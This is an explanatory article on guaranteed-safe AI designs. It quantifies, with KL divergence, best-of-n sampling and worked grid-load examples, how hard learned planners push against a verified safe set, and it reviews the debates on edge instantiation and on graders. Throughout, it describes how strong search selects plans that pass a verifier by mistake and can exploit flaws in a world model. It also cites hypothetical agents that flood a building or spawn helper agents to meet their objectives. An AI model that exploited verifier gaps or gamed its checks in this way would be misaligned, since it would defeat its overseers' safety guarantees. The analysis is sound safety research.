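# How hard learned AI planners push against a verified safe set

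## Background: proposals, the verified safe set and how pressure is measured

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs for using AI systems that nobody fully trusts. The AI may propose a plan, which takes effect only if a separate program can prove that it is acceptable. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Supporters argue that safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as the safety certification required for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

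A harmful plan can pass the check where the model or the statement is wrong. How often this happens depends partly on how hard the AI searches for the highest-scoring plan. A planner that produces ordinary plans will seldom reach these errors, but one that searches hard may reach them regularly, because plans at the edge of what the check permits often score best. Estimating the danger therefore requires some measure of how hard a planner searches.

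### The parts of a guaranteed-safe system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches to AI safety with three standard parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification defines, in that model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be an outright proof or a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation.

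One of their examples is a machine that synthesizes DNA to order. The world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would bar sequences useful for making pathogens or toxins. An AI "bioengineering agent" would have to show, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

Formally, a policy is a rule that turns a history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, with more than one distribution where the designers do not know the odds. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. This definition covers whole policies, but the same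 scheme can be applied to individual plans, with the verifier checking each plan before the AI carries it out.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts from weak to strong. World models range from none, through opaque learned simulators, to models that engineers have proved to be faithful simplifications of physical law. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to a proof short enough for a person to read, and only the top three of the eleven verifier levels give the strong guarantees the approach promises.

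The remaining part is the AI, here called the proposal generator. It may be a language model that writes plans as text, a policy trained by trial and error, or a search program. Dalrymple and colleagues choose not to assume anything about how developers built it. If the verifier and the world model together establish that an output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI that produced it. This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, however large the system that found it.

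Two systems from 2026 follow this pattern closely. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) describes a planner in which an untrusted source (a fixed rule, a learned policy or a language model) drafts a short sequence of actions. A trusted verifier rejects any unsafe step, and a separate test cuts the sequence off where it is safe but too costly. The system then carries out the longest certified sequence from the start of the draft and leaves the rest to a slower trusted solver. Its central requirement is that the trusted layer decides safety exactly, since otherwise the untrusted source could cause violations.

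*Containment Verification* (2026) assumes even less about the AI. Its proof allows the AI to produce any action in the required format, and shows that the software boundary around the AI stays safe whatever actions it receives. The proof does not require trusting the AI model, its prompts, its training or the way it chooses actions.

### What a proof covers and where harm gets through

A proof about a plan is valid or invalid regardless of what produced the plan. If the verifier is sound, a plan has the same status whether it came from a strong planner or a random number generator. The planner's strength can matter only where the verifier accepts a plan it should have rejected.

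In an example with invented numbers, a grid operator lets an AI plan how much power to send over a transmission line. Each plan is described by a single number, its load, as a fraction of the capacity that the world model assigns to the line. The verifier accepts every plan with a load up to 1.00. The real line runs hotter than the model predicts and becomes dangerous above a load of 0.90.

The verified safe set contains all plans with loads up to 1.00, while the truly safe set contains only those with loads up to 0.90. Plans in the gap between 0.90 and 1.00 do harm even though the verifier accepts them, so a plan with a load of 0.95 is a false accept. Verifiers also reject some harmless plans, which deprives the operator of some useful power but injures nobody.

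In the example, the gap comes from an error in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose several ways to handle such errors. Designers can build their uncertainty into the model, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. They can also represent people and other complex systems by a range of possible behaviours and make the verifier check every one. The proposed definition also requires the model to overstate the AI's possible effects where this is feasible. Each measure shrinks the gap but usually leads the verifier to reject more plans that are harmless. Errors can also arise below the model's level of detail. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not describe.

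The gap can also open when the specification omits a harm. The grid operator might write a rule against overheating but forget one about the hospital that loses its backup supply when the line runs full. The model would then predict the outcome correctly, but the verifier would still pass the plan because no rule forbids that outcome. Such omissions become more likely as systems take on open-ended work. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and "harm" itself has disputed edge cases.

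The last source is a flaw in the verifier, such as a bug in the proof checker or in the compiler that turns checked code into a running program. The trusted base in *Containment Verification* matches these three sources fairly well. It includes the boundary policy, which serves as the specification, and the abstraction that links real events to modelled ones, along with the assumption that every real effect of the AI passes through the modelled interface. It also includes a small piece of connecting code and the verifier and compiler of Dafny, the programming language used for the proofs. A mistake in any of these would let harm through despite a formally perfect proof.

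According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof covering n steps should satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

When a planner chooses the steps, the bound holds only if ε covers the plans it actually selects. An engineer might estimate ε by comparing the model with the world on typical operations. But a planner that prefers high-scoring steps may choose ones that score well because the model is wrong about them, and the model's error rate on those steps is then higher than the rate the engineer measured.

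Dalrymple and colleagues accept a version of this point for the specification. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is strong at optimizing or planning. The framework therefore allows any generator, as long as the specification and the world model are good enough for that generator.

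### Why an exact maximizer stops at the limit

If the operator earns more from every extra unit of power, a plan's score rises with its load. A load of 0.97 is then not the best choice, because the verifier also accepts 0.98, which earns more. The same reasoning rules out every load below 1.00. A planner that takes the highest-scoring allowed plan (the argmax) must therefore choose exactly 1.00, which lies in the gap.

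A plan that meets a verified limit with little or no margin is a boundary solution, and AI-safety writers call the tendency of maximizers to produce such plans edge instantiation. It appears when the limit binds, meaning that the planner could score higher without the limit. If the earnings peaked at a load of 0.70 and fell after that, the maximizer would stop at 0.70 and the limit would not affect the plan. For the same reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further.

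Most generators in use sample plans instead of computing an argmax, or they run a policy whose training raised the average score without finding the maximum. The useful measure for these generators is how often they choose a plan from the gap, which depends on how far training and selection have moved them from where they started.

### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

Every sampling generator has a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan before further training or selection. Suppose the loads in the example follow a normal distribution with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.10. The true limit of 0.90 is then three standard deviations above the mean, and the verifier's limit of 1.00 is four above it. A single draw has a 0.13% chance of falling between the two limits. About three draws in 100,000 exceed 1.00, and the verifier would refuse those.

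Optimization pressure is the distance that training or selection moves the chosen plans away from this base towards high scores. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a base distribution P and a new distribution Q over the same plans y, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · ln[Q(y) / P(y)]

The ratio inside the logarithm is a plan's probability under the new process divided by its probability under the old one. The sum averages the logarithm of this ratio over the plans that the new process produces. For a continuous quantity such as load, an integral replaces the sum. The result is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

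OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure "how much optimization we have done". The result depends on the chosen starting point. If the starting point is a policy that has already been trained for months, its KL divergence from itself is zero, even if that training has driven its plans close to a limit.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to apply pressure is to draw n plans and keep the one that scores highest, a method known as best-of-n sampling. Its KL divergence from the base has a short formula:

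KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, we replace each plan's score with its rank within the base distribution, a number u between 0 and 1, so that the median plan has u = 0.5. A single random draw is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The highest of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the highest draw has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the highest draw's density, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

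The formula gives 1.4 nats for ten draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws, and concludes that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization.

Researchers long treated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Even if the process returns the better output every time, the KL divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

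The formula overstates the true divergence when outputs repeat, because drawing the same plan twice adds nothing to the choice. If no single output has a base probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, according to Beirami and colleagues. With a hundred draws and no output likelier than one in a million, that is at most 0.02 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the conditions under which the formula is exact: there must be infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own score, and the cumulative distribution of the scores must have no jumps or flat stretches. The load example meets these conditions except for the few plans that the verifier refuses, and the correction for those is negligible.

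Language models often do not meet the formula's conditions. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and found the formula already loose at around 20 draws on prompts with few likely answers, such as a question about the capital of France. If a model returns much the same routine plan every time, the formula overstates the pressure it is under.

Repeated sampling can still be harmful, as another of their examples shows. There are five possible outputs. The best one has a base probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the divergence soon levels off near 1.4 nats, when the process reliably returns the best of the four common outputs. It stays there until n approaches 10,000, then climbs towards 9.2 nats as the rare output starts to appear. If the rare output exploited a flaw in the verifier, a tester who stopped at a few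 hundred draws would probably have seen a stable system.

### How often best-of-n lands in the gap

For safety, a more direct measure is the probability that best-of-n chooses a plan from a particular region. Suppose the region has probability p under the base. The chosen plan can lie in the region only if at least one of the n draws does, so the probability of choosing from it is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. This bound holds for every scoring rule, even one designed to favour the region.

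*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a study of how systems exploit flawed scores, likewise states that the practical chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws. Every plan that best-of-n returns came from the base, so best-of-n also preserves support, in probability terms. If the grid planner never proposed a load above 0.85, no number of draws would produce one in the gap.

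In the load example, the bound is almost tight. Plans in the gap have higher loads than all other accepted plans, so drawing just one plan from the gap guarantees that the released plan comes from the gap. The table gives the results when the operator draws n plans, discards those the verifier refuses and releases the remaining plan with the highest load.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Bound np | Chance that the released plan is unsafe |
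|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 13% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | above 100% | 73% |
| Argmax | unlimited | – | 100% |

At these rates, an operator who releases one plan a day would release an unsafe one about every two years with a single draw per plan, every eleven weeks with ten draws and every eight days with a hundred. With a thousand draws, the released plan would be unsafe on three days in four. The verifier and the gap are the same in every row.

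The last row is "unlimited" because load varies continuously and any exact load has base probability zero. If the number of possible plans is finite, as with text of bounded length, the value for argmax is also finite and equals minus the logarithm of the best plan's base probability.

These results all depend on the tail of the base distribution, which is the hardest part to observe. An operator sampling the planner would need about 760 draws, on average, to see one plan in the gap. A real generator also may not follow a normal curve. If its tail were ten times heavier, so that p was 1.3%, ten draws would carry about the same risk as a hundred draws in the table.

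### Filtering plans and ranking them

In the table, the verifier first removes some plans, and the operator then picks the plan with the highest load from the rest. Only the second step drives the choice towards the edge.

When a verifier serves only as a filter, the generator draws plans until one passes, and the operator releases that plan regardless of its score. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure under the name rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of the generator's plans pass, the procedure needs 1/w draws on average. It multiplies the probability of each passing plan by 1/w and reduces the probability of every other plan to zero. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the generator's original distribution is −ln w.

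*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that, of all distributions that always satisfy a given constraint, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Filtering preserves the relative odds of any two acceptable plans, so it doesn't favor plans at the edge of the safe set over plans in the middle.

The grid planner has a pass rate of 99.997%, and filtering shifts its distribution by 0.00003 nats. About two in 10,000 released plans have loads between 0.95 and 1.00, the same share as in the base distribution. If the operator instead releases the highest-load plan from every thousand draws, 18% of released plans fall in that band.

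A filter can still release many unsafe plans if the generator already tends to propose loads near or above the limit. The unsafe share of released plans is p/w, where p is the base probability of the gap and w is the pass rate. Suppose demand rises and the planner's typical load becomes 1.20, with the same spread. Only 2.3% of its plans now pass, so the filter needs 44 draws on average and applies 3.8 nats of pressure. Of the plans that pass, 94% lie in the gap. The filter doesn't favour high loads among passing plans, but nearly all the passing plans from such a generator have loads just under the limit. A low pass rate is itself a warning, and an operator can measure it without knowing the true limit.

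Kim and colleagues explain why training the generator to respect the constraint doesn't guarantee compliance without the filter. Standard fine-tuning lowers the probability of a forbidden output but never brings it to zero. They also prove, on the widely held assumption that P ≠ NP, that for some constraints no efficient model that generates one word at a time can reproduce the filtered distribution exactly. They recommend training the model towards the filtered distribution and keeping the filter at the end.

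That kind of training makes refusals rarer while aiming for the same mix of acceptable plans, and in principle it adds no preference for high loads. Training for high scores adds such a preference before the verifier sees any plan. A system that only filters plans at release can therefore still be under strong pressure from the objective used to train its generator.

### Equal KL, unequal risk

Suppose the grid operator trains the planner to prefer high loads instead of drawing many plans. A common training objective rewards the average score and subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base. Mroueh and Beirami et al. both note that the best solution multiplies the base probability of each plan by an exponential function of its score. If the loads are normally distributed, this moves the mean without changing the spread. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the mean moves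 from 0.60 to 0.80.

For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance. Here that is 0.20² / (2 × 0.10²) = 2 nats. Best-of-20 on the untrained planner gives almost the same divergence, 2.05 nats.

With one draw and no ranking, the verifier passes 97.7% of the trained planner's plans, and about 14% of those are unsafe. Best-of-20 selection gives an unsafe rate of 2.6%. To reach 14% by selection alone, the operator would need about 114 draws, which is 3.7 nats of pressure.

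The reason is that the two methods distribute their KL divergence differently. Best-of-20 can make a plan at most 20 times as likely as before. The trained planner has no such limit, and is about 55 times as likely as the base to propose a load near 0.90 and about 400 times as likely to propose one near 1.00. KL divergence is an average over all the plans the new process produces, so large changes in the probability of plans that remain rare hardly affect it.

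The mean load barely distinguishes best-of-20 (0.79) from the trained planner (0.80). But selection also narrows the spread from 0.10 to about 0.05, so fewer best-of-20 choices exceed 0.90. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns in general terms that selection can change a distribution's shape and concentration as well as its mean.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude, for a related reason, that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different methods, though it gives clean trends within one method. They optimized language models against a learned score in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards outputs that earn reward. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for a given effect. The divergence grows roughly as the logarithm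 of n with best-of-n, and it grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps with reinforcement learning. Some of that divergence can come from changes in the policy that are unrelated to the score.

In their experiments, reinforcement learning changed the average score less per nat than selection did. In the load example, training produces more unsafe plans per nat than selection does. These results are compatible because the example assumes training that wastes no KL and concerns a rare region instead of an average score. Only measurement can show how a real training run compares with best-of-n at equal KL.

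KL can be wasted, but Gao and colleagues also point out that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while using little KL. In the load example, suppose a process shifts probability into the gap and otherwise leaves the relative odds of all plans unchanged. With 2 nats, it can make about 40% of its choices unsafe, the largest share any process can reach at that KL. With 6.6 nats, which is minus the logarithm of the gap's base probability, it can choose from the gap every time. At 2 nats, the same planner and verifier can therefore produce an unsafe share of 2.6%, 14% or 40%, depending on which plans the pressure favours.

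## The view that designers should assume an exact maximizer

An operator who cannot tell which of these shares applies can design for the worst case by assuming that the planner always finds the highest-scoring plan the verifier accepts, and shrinking the verified safe set until even that plan does no harm. For the grid, this means lowering the verified limit from 1.00 to 0.90 or less.

How much this assumption requires depends on what the operator knows about the planner's objective. If the operator knows that the score rises with load, only the plan exactly at the limit has to be safe. If the objective could be anything, any plan in the gap could be the highest-scoring one, so the design is safe only when the gap is empty.

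### Edge instantiation

The best-known argument for assuming a maximizer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Arbital web entry *Edge instantiation* gives it in full. Designers write a score that ought to be high for an ordinary outcome they have in mind, but the score covers only some features of that outcome. A maximizer sets the remaining features to whatever values raise the score most, and those values are usually extreme. The highest-scoring plan therefore tends to be a bizarre version of what the designers wanted, or something else entirely.

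The step about remaining features comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, by AI Impacts, quotes his general argument that if an objective depends on only k of a system's n variables, optimizing it will often push the other variables to extremes, including any that people care about.

Yudkowsky's example is a reply to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. A maximizer would fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiley faces, because more of them fit if they are smaller. It would always choose this strange plan, even though a plan picked at random from all those that produce smiles might well be ordinary.

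The argument assumes that a maximizer will not follow its designers' intentions unless they design it to, and that human values are too complex to write down completely. It also assumes that a maximizer is likely to set variables to extreme values, but *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that this is true only if the planner knows its environment perfectly, which no real planner does.

In a guaranteed-safe system, the strength of this objection depends on the world model. If the model gives a single exact thermal limit, a planner that works inside the model gains nothing by staying below it. If the model gives a range of possible limits and the verifier checks them all, the verified limit is the lowest value in the range. The maximizer then stops there, which is safe as long as the true limit lies within the range.

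### Why patches may fail

Yudkowsky expects edge instantiation to survive most attempts to fix it, because when designers rule out one extreme plan, the highest-scoring plan left is another extreme one. Suppose designers tell an agent to fill a cauldron, and its score rises with the amount of water touching the inside. The agent floods the building. The designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it stays under the limit by building other agents that flood the building.

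The designers next try a score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. Extra water no longer raises the score, but the agent can still increase the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron.

Finally, they tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Flooding the building also meets that standard. If any stage of the agent's reasoning ranks plans by some other criterion, that stage can pick the flood, and the later stages will accept it. Arbital's example is a component that suggests plans while trying to minimize its own disk use.

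This last case closely resembles a guaranteed-safe system. The verifier accepts every plan that meets a fixed standard, and the generator may rank them. A pass-or-fail specification doesn't reward the planner for exceeding the standard, but it can't stop a generator with some other objective from choosing the most extreme plan that passes.

The Arbital entry presents all this as a hypothesis and supports it with thought experiments. It describes the problem as much less severe for less advanced agents and lists planners that optimize only to a limited degree as one possible solution. It adds to the case for assuming argmax by giving a reason to distrust designs that only appear to search weakly, since a single stage of strong search is enough to undo the restraint.

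### A theorem on omitted values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's observation. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. The attributes draw on shared, limited resources, so a constraint function that also rises with each attribute must stay at or below zero. Each attribute k also has a minimum value, b_k.

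The person gives a machine a fixed proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one. The machine changes the world gradually and, given unlimited time, brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or raises it without end if there is no highest value.

If this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

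The main theorem is that optimization will eventually bring the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute ensure this under some further technical conditions.

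Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the recommender shifts resources to the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Anyone who stopped watching at the peak would have seen the proxy and utility rise together.

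Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result holds whatever algorithm the machine uses, but they assume that the machine eventually reaches the best proxy value. The theorem therefore covers an inefficient learner with unlimited time, but not a planner that stops early. In the example, a recommender that stopped halfway would have left everyone better off.

In this model, a verified limit works by raising floors. If the specification requires diversity and well-being to stay at 3 or more, final utility is 18.8 instead of 14.1. The theorem's condition of a sufficiently low floor then fails for the attributes that the specification protects, but it can still hold for anything that both the specification and the objective omit, such as the hospital's backup supply in the grid example.

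The result about floors still applies to the protected attributes. Diversity and well-being both end at exactly 3, the lowest value allowed, so the plan is unsafe if the true safe minimum is 3.5. This happens only when the limit constrains the plan, as it does for line temperature, because cooler lines carry less power.

The assumption of a fixed proxy need not hold for a guaranteed-safe design, because operators can release plans one at a time and revise the objective or the specification in between. In the model, these revisions guarantee improvement if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and always works on the attributes that matter most at that moment. If the machine might waste resources, only switching it off immediately protects the person in the worst case.

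Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the machine holds every omitted attribute constant. A verifier could in principle enforce this, but its designers would have to specify the attributes they had omitted.

### The optimizer's curse

Selecting the option with the highest estimated value also causes trouble when the objective omits nothing, if the planner's estimates are noisy. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and their values are estimated with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a person who picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and 3.24 with a thousand.

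The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ more. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error.

The curse affects learned policies as well as explicit search. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent that can either stop and get no reward or enter a state with many available actions. Each action gives an average reward of −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent tries ten actions once each, the highest reward will average about 1.44, so the agent may learn to enter the state even though the average reward there is negative.

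A verifier that is right on average can fail in the same way. Suppose the grid's world model predicts that ten plans will each bring the line to exactly its permitted temperature, but the real temperatures vary around that limit with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Suppose also that earnings rise with the real temperature, because plans that carry more current earn more and run hotter. A plan picked at random is at the limit on average, but the plan that earns the most averages 3.1 degrees above it. With a thousand such plans, the top earner averages 6.5 degrees above. A planner that maximizes earnings therefore ends up with the plan whose temperature the model underestimates most, even if it has no knowledge of the model's errors.

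In this example, a hundredfold increase in search only doubles the excess temperature, because normally distributed errors rarely get very large. If the model is occasionally wrong by 50 degrees, a wider search could do far more damage.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, since identifying the best option is a different task from accurately estimating how good the selected option is. A verifier needs an accurate estimate for the selected plan, so its designers need a realistic idea of how large the model's errors can be. They can estimate this for measurement noise, but hardly for mechanisms that nobody thought to model.

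### Hard tasks need strong search

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, raised a related difficulty in the comments on an early draft of Dalrymple's plan, the Open Agency Architecture. In his summary, people would build a world model and write a logical statement whose proof would yield a policy for some very demanding task, and an untrusted, highly capable system would search for the proof. He remarked that anything able to find such a policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

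He still thought such a statement would be valuable, even if it could not withstand a superintelligent adversary. In the same comments, Dalrymple expected few exploitable holes that an AI could find by working out that real physics differs from the best available theory.

A system need not be hostile to put pressure on the verifier, because a search for plans that pass also finds plans that pass by mistake. Harder tasks need longer searches. If only one in a million of a generator's plans passes, a plain filter needs a million draws on average and applies 13.8 nats of pressure. If one in ten million of the generator's plans passes by mistake, a tenth of all released plans are false accepts. For an easier task, where one in ten plans passes and the same fraction passes by mistake, false accepts would be one in a million released plans.

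Dalrymple and colleagues warn that stronger planners need more accurate specifications, which fits this arithmetic, since harder tasks require a smaller gap. They also use worst-case reasoning to argue against relying on tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

### The competition argument

According to the competition argument, if developers responded by building planners that search less, that restraint would not last. If two developers start with equal abilities and resources and only one builds a maximizer, that developer should win. In the grid example, a planner that draws one plan delivers an average load of 0.60, while an exact maximizer delivers 1.00, or two-thirds more. Operators who hold back would lose business, so a safety case should not depend on their restraint.

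Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who rejects argmax as a model of real planners, replied that exhaustive search is a handicap because it wastes computation and turns up the plans most likely to fool the agent's own evaluations. The agent must then spend more effort making those evaluations robust. An agent that foresaw this would leave much of the plan space unexplored.

The grid example gives some support to the point about waste. Twenty draws raise the average load from 0.60 to 0.79, and a thousand raise it to about 0.92. Finding a plan between 0.99 and 1.00 takes about 60,000 draws on average. But these figures are for random sampling. An ordinary optimization program would find the limit at once because the plan is a single number, though exact maximization is infeasible for some other problems.

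Competition can make planners dangerous without driving them all the way to the maximum. At a thousand draws, 73% of the released plans are already unsafe.

The point about hardening applies best to an agent whose objective is the real result, because acting on a mistaken evaluation makes that result worse. A generator rewarded for its verified score loses no reward when the verifier is wrong, unless its developers also penalize it for the resulting damage.

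### When the assumption is worth its cost

The view holds only if argmax fairly approximates how real generators behave, or if it is inaccurate but its drawbacks are small enough for it to serve as a design assumption.

Approximating a planner as an exact maximizer (argmax) assumes more than Yudkowsky, the approximation's best-known supporter, does. He put a probability of 75% on the claim that any agent capable enough to matter for humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimization pressure, but such pressure can still leave a planner well short of the exact maximum.

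Designers who assume an exact maximizer can lose very little load if the planner turns out to be a weaker optimizer. Suppose the grid operator, unsure of the true limit, lowers the verified limit to 0.80. A planner that draws one plan at a time has 2.3% of its proposals refused, and the average load of its released plans falls only from 0.600 to 0.594. An exact maximizer's load falls by one-fifth, from 1.00 to 0.80, but without the lower limit all its plans would be unsafe.

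This works because the grid has plenty of useful plans well inside the limit and the operator knows which direction is dangerous. When the objective is unknown, designers have to close the whole gap, including parts that their own planner would never reach. *Containment Verification* does this by proving a narrow property of a software boundary for every possible action. For a specification as broad as "never give harmful advice", a verifier that strict might reject nearly everything useful, or the designers might never complete the proof. The assumption could then leave them with no usable system, so it would matter a great deal whether their planner really behaves like a maximizer.

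## The view that learned planners do not maximize

Besides remarking that exhaustive search wastes computation, Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an exact maximizer is a poor model of any capable planner, and that designers who try to build one create a system that works against their own checks. He had two designs in mind. In one, an AI evaluates every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest utility. In the other, an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high score.

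### Wanting a high score and wanting the outcome

In Turner's example, people want an AI to make diamonds, and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield. Some plans get high estimates because they would yield many diamonds, and others because the grader overestimates them. An actor that selects plans only for high estimates has no reason to avoid the overestimated ones, and a wider search turns up more extreme overestimates. This is the optimizer's curse, and it is strongest under argmax, which considers every plan, including the one the grader overestimates most. Turner doubts that Smith and Winkler's correction would solve the problem, because it relies on an accurate prior, and a very wide search would also find plans that score well because of errors in the prior.

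He illustrates the alternative with two schoolboys. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, while the other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. As the boy who wants approval gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans higher when they keep him near the gym. Eventually he looks for whatever argument or strange signal would raise her rating most, even if it has nothing to do with schoolwork. The boy who wants to work hard can also misjudge plans, but he tries to avoid the ones he would misjudge because following them would mean getting less work done.

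Turner objects to planners that pursue mainly or only a grader's output, not to graders as such. Someone who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader harmlessly.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that the same conflict exists in both designs. An AI that wants diamonds pursues its own concept of a diamond, which may differ from its programmer's. If it finds a way to make something that only it would count as a diamond, the programmer will think it has exploited a loophole, just as if it had fooled a grader.

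The grid example supports Byrnes. A planner whose goal is delivered power itself, rather than a high score, still loads the line to 1.00 if avoiding overheating is not also one of its goals. It would load the line less only if it also had the goal of keeping the line safe and assigned some probability to the true limit being lower.

### Few plans, drawn from habit

Turner also claims that most planning happens before the planner considers specific plans. He says he usually considers three at most. Learned habits bring those few to mind, and quick judgements guide what he thinks about next. A planner like this seldom considers the plans that would fool it most. If it can reflect on its own methods, it will also try to avoid them.

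Another participant in the discussion noted that a bare argmax agent cannot do this, because it predicts the result of each plan but not the result of its method of choosing plans.

Even with the same underlying model, sampling an output can give a very different result from searching for the highest-scoring one. One commenter imagined using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of one). The commenter expected ordinary sampling to produce a reasonable essay, and a search for the highest-scoring text to produce something like the word "good" repeated 600 times.

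Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that a planner is not safe just because it considers few plans. He argued that, whatever happens inside an AI, its plans can achieve much only if something has selected them strongly. If the AI weighs only two or three plans, most of that selection happened in the process that produced them.

When the operator releases the plan with the highest load out of three accepted plans from the grid planner, that plan is unsafe 0.4% of the time if the planner is untrained and 36% of the time if training has moved its mean load to 0.80.

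Shah considered several reasons why a short list of plans might still be safe. The AI could stay close to plans whose results people have already seen, which he thought would help until the work required new ones. Its designers could give it good values, but training can instil slightly wrong ones. For example, an AI rewarded for making pretty, transparent rocks might fill the universe with quartz instead of diamonds. Weak selection would also help, but he did not expect such a system to be very capable.

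Another commenter argued that if searching for high-scoring plans proves useful, safety researchers will have to find a way to get its benefits without the danger, unless they can persuade everyone not to build it. Turner answered that he does not oppose planning, only designs that require a grader to withstand every plan the AI can think of.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also made the competition argument, argued that people plan much as Turner describes, yet they fall for scams, join cults and talk themselves into destructive ideologies. He added that an AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as one, and would then come across dangerous plans anyway. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had thought. But he noted that most of Dai's cases involve other people who shape ideas to win converts, and he did not think Dai's cases affected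 his objection to graders.

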